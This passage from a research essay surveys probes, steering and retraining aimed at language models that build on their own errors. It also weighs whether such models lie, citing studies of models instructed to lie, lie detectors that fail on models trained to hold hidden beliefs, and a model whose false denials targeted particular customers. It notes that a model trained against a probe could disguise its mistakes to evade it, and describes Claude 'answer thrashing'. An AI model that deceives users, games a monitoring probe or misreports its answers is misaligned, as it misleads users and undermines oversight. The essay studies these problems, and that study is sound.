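Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that steering at one layer and one position may be too crude. They steered at the last position before the answer began, when there was no false statement for the model to register, and steering cannot supply a fact that the model never stored. The result is evidence against using this particular intervention to correct wrong answers, but it has no bearing on what a model does with an internal sign that an answer it has already given is false.

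### A small model with exact labels

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, were able to search far more widely because their model has only 3 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on a puzzle in which it combines six given numbers, two at a time, to reach a target, and can write BACK to undo a step. If the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, but multiplying 10 by 50 and then subtracting 75 reaches the target. A program can check after every step whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact.

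The researchers constructed directions in three ways: from a probe's weights, from the difference between average activations, and by direct optimisation. In the third, they kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted an added vector to maximise the probability of a correct final answer. This vector provides the most demanding comparison because it doesn't depend on a probe having found the right direction.

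By the end of an attempt, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94, but steering didn't reliably improve answers. On 256 test problems, the best attention-head steering with an optimised vector improved five answers and worsened three, while the best with a difference of averages improved five and worsened four. Steering all 22 available heads along the probe's directions improved three answers and worsened seven. Steering before every arithmetic step changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Reversing the direction didn't help consistently either. The interventions did affect the model's behaviour, changing how long its attempts were and how often it wrote BACK.

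This is good evidence that a direction can predict success very well and still be useless for producing it, even with perfect labels. It doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the model solves about 71% of such puzzles. Roughly 74 of the 256 answers could therefore have been improved, and a method that fixed one in twenty of those would have changed about four. The labels also mark dead ends rather than falsehoods; for example, "6 × 75 = 450" is true but unhelpful. A model trained only on number puzzles may also organise such information quite differently from a large assistant.

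### Steering towards doubt

Researchers have had more success changing whether a model checks its work than changing whether it is right. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for several reasoning habits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and tested them on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

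Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, took a direction from a base model's activations and added it to those of a reasoning model trained from that base model, which made the reasoning model backtrack more. The direction did not correspond to words such as "wait", so it wasn't just making those words more likely. The base model already had a representation that reasoning training later tied to backtracking. A model could also carry information about its errors before training teaches it to act on that information, although a direction that triggers backtracking need not represent an error.

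Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction that tracks whether the current approach is working. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. To compute the direction, they took a reply from just after the assistant had discovered the rule and subtracted the average activation before the reply satisfies the rule from the average afterwards. In Qwen3-8B, activation along this direction drops just before the model backtracks. Steering towards lower values increased backtracking on competition mathematics problems, and steering towards higher values reduced it.

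The axis also responds to planted errors. Jiang and colleagues placed correct or corrupted solutions to 225 programming problems in the assistant's turn, and the correct ones scored higher on average. The gap was largest for shuffled lines (Cohen's *d* of 1.05), smaller for single-letter variable names (0.69), and smaller still for real bugs. Renaming variables doesn't make a program wrong, so a low score can mean only that the code looks odd. Still, the axis reacts to mistakes in the assistant's own turn and influences whether the same model backtracks.

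*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports more precise measurements from three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Each time a model proposed an answer during its reasoning, the researchers had it complete a sentence rating its confidence from 0 to 9. The difference between the average activations for high and low ratings gave them a confidence direction. Subtracting this direction at the end of a proposal raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points.

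Another direction, computed from the difference between final proposals and those the model went on to reconsider, changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did but hardly affected the confidence ratings. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so quite different directions can drive the same behaviour. An experimenter who blocks one may therefore see no change because the other still drives it.

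Steering was also more effective than rewriting at making a model reconsider. In Qwen3-32B, Cheng and colleagues raised the chance of a backtracking word by 31.6 points when they replaced the final proposal with a hedged version. They raised it by 55.3 points when they kept the original wording and subtracted confidence at the last token.

A model that doubts an answer doesn't necessarily find a better one. When the researchers kept subtracting confidence from a proposed answer midway through the reasoning onwards, the models wrote about 2,500 more tokens and proposed an answer nearly five more times on average, but accuracy changed little. This isn't a fair test of whether more doubt could help, because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept accuracy roughly constant. Even without steering, though, the models proposed only one distinct answer in 84% to 89% of attempts, repeating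 it several times. Most of their backtracking led to the same answer again. For example, a model that writes "Wait" after 190 may repeat the multiplication and get it wrong again.

Some doubt seems useful. Steering slightly toward confidence from the start shortened the reasoning by 8% to 20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on competition problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Delaying the steering until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also caution that steering shows the effect a direction can have at the strength they applied, and that a model may rely on it less in normal operation.

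None of these studies lowered the model's confidence only in wrong claims. A test of this would make the same change to the model's internal state after the wrong product, 190, and after the right one, 180, then compare how often the model corrects the wrong product with how often it abandons the right one.

The push might also need separate tuning for a conversation that has already gone wrong. Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on the token just before Gemma answers a yes/no question, to predict whether the correct answer is yes. In a new conversation, steering along the probe's direction made the model lean towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made it lean towards "no" on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the push worked as it had in a new conversation. The experiment doesn't test whether the reversed marks of truth influence what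 the model says, because they measured those marks on the answer itself, one token after the point where they steered. But a direction tuned on fresh questions can backfire once the model has accepted a falsehood in a conversation, which is when someone would want to use it against snowballing.

### Repairing the text when a probe fires

Another option is to leave the activations alone and use the probe to decide when to change the text. Yuan and colleagues sampled twelve attempts at each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score.

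| How the answer is chosen | Qwen2.5-3B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, always taking the likeliest token | 60% | 70% |
| A random attempt out of twelve | 56% | 72% |
| The probe's choice out of twelve | 62% | 70% |
| The most common answer among the twelve | 75% | 75% |
| A perfect choice out of twelve | 88% | 91% |

The probe did little better than chance at choosing among finished attempts, and taking the most common answer worked much better. This kind of selection changes nothing inside the model, so the result can't show whether the signal is causal, though Yuan and colleagues count it among their evidence that it isn't. The probe ranks attempts at the same problem poorly, as one would expect if it relies mainly on the problem's difficulty.

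In their retry experiment, asking the models to revise every attempt lowered accuracy by three points. When the researchers asked for revisions only of wrong attempts, accuracy rose by one point, from 60% to 61% in the smaller model and from 70% to 71% in the larger. Even perfect error detection would therefore have helped very little with this kind of revision. Yet when the models made three fresh attempts, at least one was right for 73% of problems in the smaller model and 84% in the larger. The models could seldom correct a wrong solution by revising it, though they could often solve the problem by starting again.

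Goel and colleagues tried three responses to a planted error. They told the model to recheck, they had it write the earlier step again and substituted the new version, or they sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest error score. An answer counts as rescued if it changes from wrong to right, and as broken if it changes from right to wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the counts over 65 problems with a planted error were:

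| Response when the probe fires | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the earlier step | 21 | 16 |
| Choose among four next steps | 4 | 1 |

Choosing among next steps also rescued four answers and broke none in Llama-3.1-8B, and Goel and colleagues consider it the safest of the three. The numbers are too small to support a ranking. If rescuing and breaking were equally likely, a result at least as lopsided as four against none would turn up one time in eight, and 21 against 16 about half the time. (The abstract says that the instruction to recheck broke answers at roughly the rate it rescued them, which is true of this model only in the sense that both counts are zero.)

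Replacing the step worked best when the error was a wrong unit, correcting seven answers and making one correct answer wrong. When the error was in a percentage, it did more harm than good, correcting two answers and making four wrong. After the replacement, the probe fired in 32% to 39% of cases, down from nearly all, but accuracy did not improve by a comparable amount. Goel and colleagues infer that what the probe detects is not necessarily the direct cause of the wrong answers.

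The planted errors, however, had lowered the models' accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points, or three to five answers out of 65. The net gain of five correct answers from replacing the step is therefore about as much as undoing the errors could bring. We can't tell from this experiment how well the method would work for a model that usually succeeds when the earlier step is right.

Knowing exactly which parts of a text are wrong may not be enough to fix them. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, using the whole response as context. An experimenter can blank out any part of the text and have the model fill it in again. They trained the model on small Sudoku puzzles, in which every cell has one correct digit, and examined the 77 puzzles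 it got wrong.

When all the wrong cells of a puzzle were reopened and everything else was kept, the model repaired only 6 of the 77 puzzles. It tended to restore its mistakes. When a single wrong cell was blanked, the same wrong digit had an average probability of 0.869, which rose to 0.962 with a sixteen-step wait. Reopening some of the earlier reasoning as well repaired 13 puzzles with the best fixed amount, and 15 when the best amount was chosen for each puzzle using its known solution.

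Oh and colleagues conclude that the surrounding text keeps supporting the error, much as a conversation that still contains 190 supports 380. That explains why correcting the cells alone so often failed. It may not explain the 62 puzzles that stayed wrong even with the best choice, because the model may have been unable to solve some of them. The model also always took its most probable digit, so it could not try a less likely one.

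Their own method does much better because it rewrites whole passages. After each block of 32 tokens, a verifier estimates whether the response will end in a correct answer. If the estimate is low, the model writes four new versions of the block, and the best-scoring one replaces the original if it scores higher. On three sets of mathematics problems, this corrected 265 wrong answers. The overall gains in accuracy imply that it also made about 28 right answers wrong. Across five benchmarks, including two of programming problems, average accuracy rose from 35.3% to 43.4%, with roughly 2 to 3.5 times the computation.

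Unlike the probes that failed at selection, this verifier was trained to rank correct attempts at a question above incorrect ones, using four attempts at each of 2,000 mathematics questions. It also has its own trained weights inside a copy of the model. Its success shows that a good detector can guide repairs, but it does not show that the original model had already registered its errors.

### Training on the signal

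Steering and rewriting both leave the model's weights unchanged. If a model has an internal signal that its answer is false, but the signal doesn't affect what it says, training might connect the two. Yuan and colleagues describe this as an untested possibility. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a way to do it for factual errors. When a probe flags part of a response, the model has to reassess what it wrote. One probe then scores retractions and another scores corrections, and training uses these scores as rewards.

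A model trained against a probe may learn to satisfy it without fixing the underlying fault. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, reduced this risk in work on a different fault, padding, in which the model keeps reasoning after it could already give the right answer. They trained a probe to recognise padding, then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded attempts more likely. An attempt with too much padding earned no reward, even if its answer was correct. The probe read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, rather than from the model in training, as that copy processed the text that the trained model wrote. The trained model could therefore lower its padding score only by writing something different.

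On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of attempts that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A separate model that judged the attempts without seeing the probe's scores also found an improvement, rating 73% of them free of the fault, up from 49%. The effect on accuracy was mixed. It rose from 77.8% to 83.0% on GSM8K, while on LiveCodeBench the final model solved 18.3% of problems, against 21.4% with ordinary training. (The main results give a rise from 30% to 37% on LiveCodeBench, but those are the best scores each model reached during training.)

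Training on a probe's signal can change what a model writes in ways that an independent judge notices. Parekh and Goyal did not train on errors, and by their definition an attempt that never reaches the right answer contains no padding. Using the method against snowballing would mean withholding the reward from attempts that build on a step the probe marks as false. The frozen copy would prevent the model from changing its activations to evade the probe, but the model could still change its wording. If the probe responded to odd-looking steps rather than false ones, the model could earn the reward by making its mistakes look more ordinary.

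## Whether building on a claim registered as false is dishonest

A model that answers 380 while a probe marks its earlier 190 as false seems to know better than it lets on. We usually call people who do this dishonest, and the argument for saying the same of the model has three premises:

1. The model represents the claim that 12 × 15 is 190 as false.
2. It asserts that claim, or asserts something that relies on it.
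3. Asserting what one takes to be false is dishonest.

If all three hold, the model is dishonest. A probe can provide evidence only for the first, and that evidence helps show dishonesty only if representing a claim as false amounts to disbelieving it.

### Whether the mark is a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods of reading a model's beliefs from its activations. The first, a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that they rebuilt on Meta's LLaMA 30b, classified scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. The second method, by Burns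 and colleagues, needs no labels and looks for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. It was right only 50% to 57% of the time, usually because it had learned which sentences contained a negation rather than which were true.

Those failures are now outdated, since probes on newer models often handle negation well. The same paper's conceptual objections have held up better. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. The true statements in such a set are also the ones that most people believe and that anyone can verify online, so a probe that detects how widely a statement is believed, rather than whether it is true, would pass the usual tests.

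A probe that tracks truth may not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own bad predictions. A probe could likewise be accurate without detecting anything the model acts on.

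None of this shows that models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model may have to track what is true to predict text well, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. They therefore reject the popular argument that models must lack beliefs because a system built to predict the next word has no use for truth.

The same two philosophers later set out what a representation would need in order to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

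- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it stays consistent under negation, logical combination and rephrasing. A model that marks "12 × 15 = 190" as false should do the same for "190 is the product of 12 and 15".
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works across subjects.
- Use: the model draws on it, as one draws on a belief, in working out what to write.

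In one example of a model using its representation of truth, the model is advising someone who has to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter shifts the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation to choose its advice.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these requirements to actual models. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and training on varied data gave truth directions consistent across subjects. These results are decent support for speaking of beliefs in some models. They don't settle whether the mark on one wrong product in one conversation is a belief. Steering experiments on error signals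 have also mostly failed to improve answers. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief has to be within a conversation, which matters if a few turns of agreement can reverse the mark.

If a mark must be used to count as a belief, then the less the model uses it, the weaker the case for dishonesty. If the mark on 190 affects nothing the model writes, it isn't a belief, and the model hasn't gone against its own view. The model can be called dishonest only if it uses the mark for some purposes and not for others. For example, it might use the mark to answer "no" when the user asks whether 190 is right, but not when the user asks for the double. An experimenter could check this by removing the mark and seeing whether the "no" becomes a "yes" in the same conversation. People also hold beliefs that they fail to apply, so a mark of this kind could reasonably count as a belief.

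### Whether the model asserts anything

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that an asserter must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have the function of describing things, and those who interact with it must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. They think a language model without fine-tuning fails the first requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second. If they are right, such a chatbot cannot lie, even when its activations register its claim as false.

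That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the way people ask chatbots questions and act on the answers. *Chatting with Bots* finds merit in both sides and proposes an intermediate category, proto-assertion, based on how the ability to assert develops. Another option is that a chatbot makes proxy assertions on behalf of a person or company. This gives users someone to sanction, but it doesn't support the accusation of lying. If the company asserts that 12 × 15 is 190, whether it lied depends on what the company believes, and nobody there has a view on that answer.

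Even if chatbots can assert, much of what they write isn't assertion. A model asked to play a character speaks for the character, as an actor does, and the evidence on personas shows that it can do so while its internal signs that the character's beliefs are false hardly change. Probes also don't reliably detect when a model is only acting. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona.

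Calculating with a premise that someone else has supplied isn't asserting the premise. A pupil told to assume that 12 × 15 is 190 and double it should write 380. The conversation with the assistant is different because the user believes the 190 rather than merely assuming it. The user got that number from the assistant and will take the 380 as a real price.

A prefill complicates this further, because the model didn't write the 190. Someone who finishes a colleague's letter becomes responsible for the colleague's part only on signing it. An assistant's next reply works a little like that signature, since the user sees a single speaker throughout. But the model has no separate step for reading the earlier turns and declining responsibility for them, unless it has been trained to take one.

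### Lying with and without an intention to deceive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it. By this definition, an actor on stage doesn't lie, because the actor doesn't intend the audience to believe the statement. Keeping quiet about an error isn't lying either, because it involves no statement.

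The encyclopedia also describes the palter, a true statement meant to mislead. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. "Twice that result is 380" is also true but leaves the user with a false belief about the price. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that aren't false, and argues that probes trained to detect falsehood can miss this. So a model could rely on a false claim without lying and still mislead, which makes the "relies on" part of the second premise weaker than it looks.

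Many philosophers now deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. It is widely accepted that lying involves asserting something one disbelieves, as Viebahn notes in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, but philosophers disagree about whether it requires anything more. The main counterexamples are bald-faced lies. Suppose a boy tells the head teacher he wasn't in the corridor just after they have both watched a film of him there. He can't expect to be believed, yet most people would say he is lying. *Lying and Deception: A Happy Marriage* defends the older view that lying requires an intention to deceive, partly on the ground that we can't explain some of the moral features of lying without it.

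For language models, the choice between these accounts matters a great deal, because snowballing gives little sign of any aim to deceive. A falsehood that appears only when it is useful would be evidence of such an aim. The Bird Labs model's denials, for example, were false only for the customers it was steering. To test for something similar in snowballing, an experimenter could vary whether the user can check the product. A model that corrects 190 for a user with a calculator but builds on it for a user without one would be acting like a deceiver. If the model writes 380 for both users, the simplest explanation is that it continues from whatever the conversation contains.

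Researchers who study lying in models usually avoid the problem by putting the intention into the prompt. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, similarly distinguish two quantities on questions to which the model knows the answer:

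$$P(\text{hallucination})=1-P(\text{truth}),\qquad P(\text{lying})=1-P(\text{truth}\mid\text{lying intent})$$

If a model answers correctly 95% of the time when asked plainly and 10% of the time when told or given a reason to lie, its hallucination rate is 5% and its lying rate is 90%. By either definition, an assistant that builds on 190 in an ordinary conversation isn't lying.

Huan and colleagues then looked for the difference inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. When they told it to lie about the capital of Australia, candidate lies such as "Sydney" appeared in its intermediate layers before it began its reply, at the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. At these tokens, the model takes in the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to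 the level of ordinary errors. Steering against the lying direction raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the model was still being prompted to lie.

When the researchers plotted the activations, truths, hallucinations and lies formed separate groups, and the hallucinations were closer to the truths than the lies were. They take this as a sign that the model has some imperfect awareness of whether its answers are true. The plot doesn't establish that, because the lies came from prompts that asked for dishonesty, while the truths and hallucinations did not. Answers to similar prompts should have similar activations whether or not the model registers which are wrong.

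The attention-head experiments are much stronger evidence, but they are evidence of a mechanism for following an instruction to lie. A snowballing conversation contains no word such as "lie" for those heads to respond to. A detector built on them would probably not flag the model when it writes 380, even if the model had registered 190 as false. The absence of a flag would be correct in that the model isn't carrying out a plan to deceive, but the answer would still be wrong.

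### Four cases

In the strongest case for calling this dishonest, an experimenter plants "12 × 15 = 190" in the assistant's turn. The model rejects 190 when asked, and a probe marks it as false, but the model still replies "2 × 12 × 15 = 380". If the model uses the signal that the probe detects, it has itself written something it disbelieves to a user who will take it as an answer. Even this case lacks an intention to deceive.

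The first premise fails in the example of the wrong inventor of the arc lamp, because there is little reason to think that the model was suppressing the truth. Its fault was adding details about a man without having reliable information about him. One can criticise that as careless or overconfident, and the remedy is to train models to indicate when they lack reliable information. Making the output follow the model's internal verdict more closely wouldn't help if there is no verdict.

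A model that continues a liar's transcript might register every line as false. If a user asks for the next scene of a play about a fraudster, the model should write convincing lies, and nobody is deceived. Similarly, a model without fine-tuning that continues a transcript from the web is meant to predict what comes next. But if the liar's lines are the assistant's own earlier turns and the user is a customer who believes them, that person relies on the next line as an answer, even though the text may be identical. The activations may also be the same, so a probe can't distinguish the play from the conversation with the customer.

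Answer thrashing is the only one of the four in which the model openly says that what it is writing is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes cases during training in which the model alternated between two answers to a problem. In one, it correctly calculated the area of a triangle as 24, wrote 48, noticed the error and wrote 48 again. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later blamed a demon. Near the end of its reasoning, it said it would give 48. Its response then derived 24 in one line and stated the area as 48 cm² in the next.

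The cause seems to have been an error in the training data, which listed 48 as the right answer, so training rewarded the model for giving it. Anthropic traced the answer back to an internal feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, described the activations at one token in the problem as recognition of a classic question whose standard answer is 48. So the model may have had two conflicting answers, one from memory and one from calculation. The card reports no truth probe results, and the evidence that the model took 48 to be false is mostly its repeated statements that 48 was wrong.

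Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the company released only to selected partners, reports thrashing in about 0.01% of training transcripts. That is roughly 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, whose rate was therefore near 0.03%. Wrong labels can't explain every case, because the model also thrashed over variable names in code. This suggests that any memorised sequence can interfere with what the model is trying to write. It usually recovered and gave the correct response, but sometimes it returned an empty answer. Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to occur at an appreciable rate in ordinary use.

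Both cards report internal signs that accompany thrashing. In Opus 4.6, a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active in these cases, but also in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress. In Mythos Preview, averaged over 40 examples, representations of emotions such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose sharply at the first wrong answer, stayed high and fell back once the model recovered. This timing is consistent with an error signal, but the representations may track failure in general, since the same model's "frustrated" representation also rose when a command-line tool kept returning nothing, where there was no false statement to mark.

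Calling thrashing a lie would be odd, because a liar doesn't usually interrupt himself to say which part is untrue, and a person who keeps saying the wrong name while trying to say the right one isn't asserting it. The model's announcement that it would give 48 is harder to excuse, since it looks more like a decision than a slip. In an interview, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as its computation being overridden from outside its reasoning, but Anthropic had shown drafts of the card to some of the instances it interviewed, so the model may only have been repeating the official explanation.

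The verdicts depend on the definition as much as on the facts:

| Case | Disbelieved statement meant to deceive | Assertion of something disbelieved | Wrong answer after an instruction to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted 190, then "2 × 12 × 15 = 380" | No sign of intent | Yes, if the mark is a belief and the model can assert | No |
| Wrong inventor of the arc lamp | No | No | No |
| Fraudster's lines in a play | No | No | Perhaps, if the request counts as an instruction |
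| Thrashing, with 48 as the final answer | No sign of intent | Perhaps, if the model chose to give it | No |

### Blame and design

A smoke detector that registers smoke but has a disconnected siren is badly made, not dishonest, and the people who sold it may be at fault. The same goes for an assistant that has a usable signal that 190 is wrong but lets the user build a price list on it. The user is misinformed whether or not the model has beliefs, so a designer can work on the problem before philosophers agree on what lying is. Thrashing is a clear example, because the reasoning was full of objections to 48 but the response gave 48 without a warning.

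An honesty standard could require an assistant to correct an earlier claim, unprompted and in the reply the user reads, before building on it, whenever the assistant would reject the claim if asked at that point in the conversation. Developers could measure compliance from outputs alone. Suppose 1,000 test conversations each contain a wrong answer to a multiplication problem. In one copy of each conversation, the tester asks whether the answer is right, and in another the tester asks for double the answer. If the model rejects 700 of the answers when asked but builds on 500 of those 700 when not asked, it fails to volunteer a correction in 71% of the 700 cases. This measure doesn't depend on a probe of the model's internal states, but the tester's question may prompt a check that the model would not otherwise have made.

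Requiring developers to act on the activations themselves is much harder to justify at present. Cooney and colleagues compared their probe with three other lie detectors. When models were merely told to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

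How good a signal has to be depends on what one does with it. Let *C* be the cost of a needless warning and *H* the harm that a justified warning prevents. Warning the user is worthwhile if the probability *p* that the flagged claim is wrong satisfies

$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

If an unflagged error does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary warning, a warning is worth giving when the probability *p* that the claim is wrong exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose that 2% of claims are wrong, and that a detector catches 82% of these but also flags 18% of correct claims. A flagged claim is then wrong with probability 0.0164/(0.0164 + 0.1764), or about 8.5%, which is slightly too low to justify a warning. If the detector flagged only 5% of correct claims, the probability would rise to 25%, and the warning would be worth giving.

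A silent recheck is less of a nuisance than a warning, so weaker signals can justify it. If the burden of rechecking is a fiftieth of the harm from an error, and rechecking always repairs a real error, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 2%. But models often can't repair errors that a probe has flagged. Sun and colleagues got Gemma to fix at most 12% of the errors they detected, and at that rate *p* would have to be about 17%. The assistant can avoid this difficulty by recalculating 12 × 15 with a calculator, but for an obscure inventor it would need to search.

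Requiring developers to disclose any error signal they know of gives them a reason not to look for one. Punishing them for every undisclosed signal, however noisy, could lead them to attach warnings to everything, and users soon learn to ignore such warnings. A better rule would require developers to test for usable signals, publish how often flagged claims turn out to be wrong, and act on a signal once it passes a threshold such as the one above.
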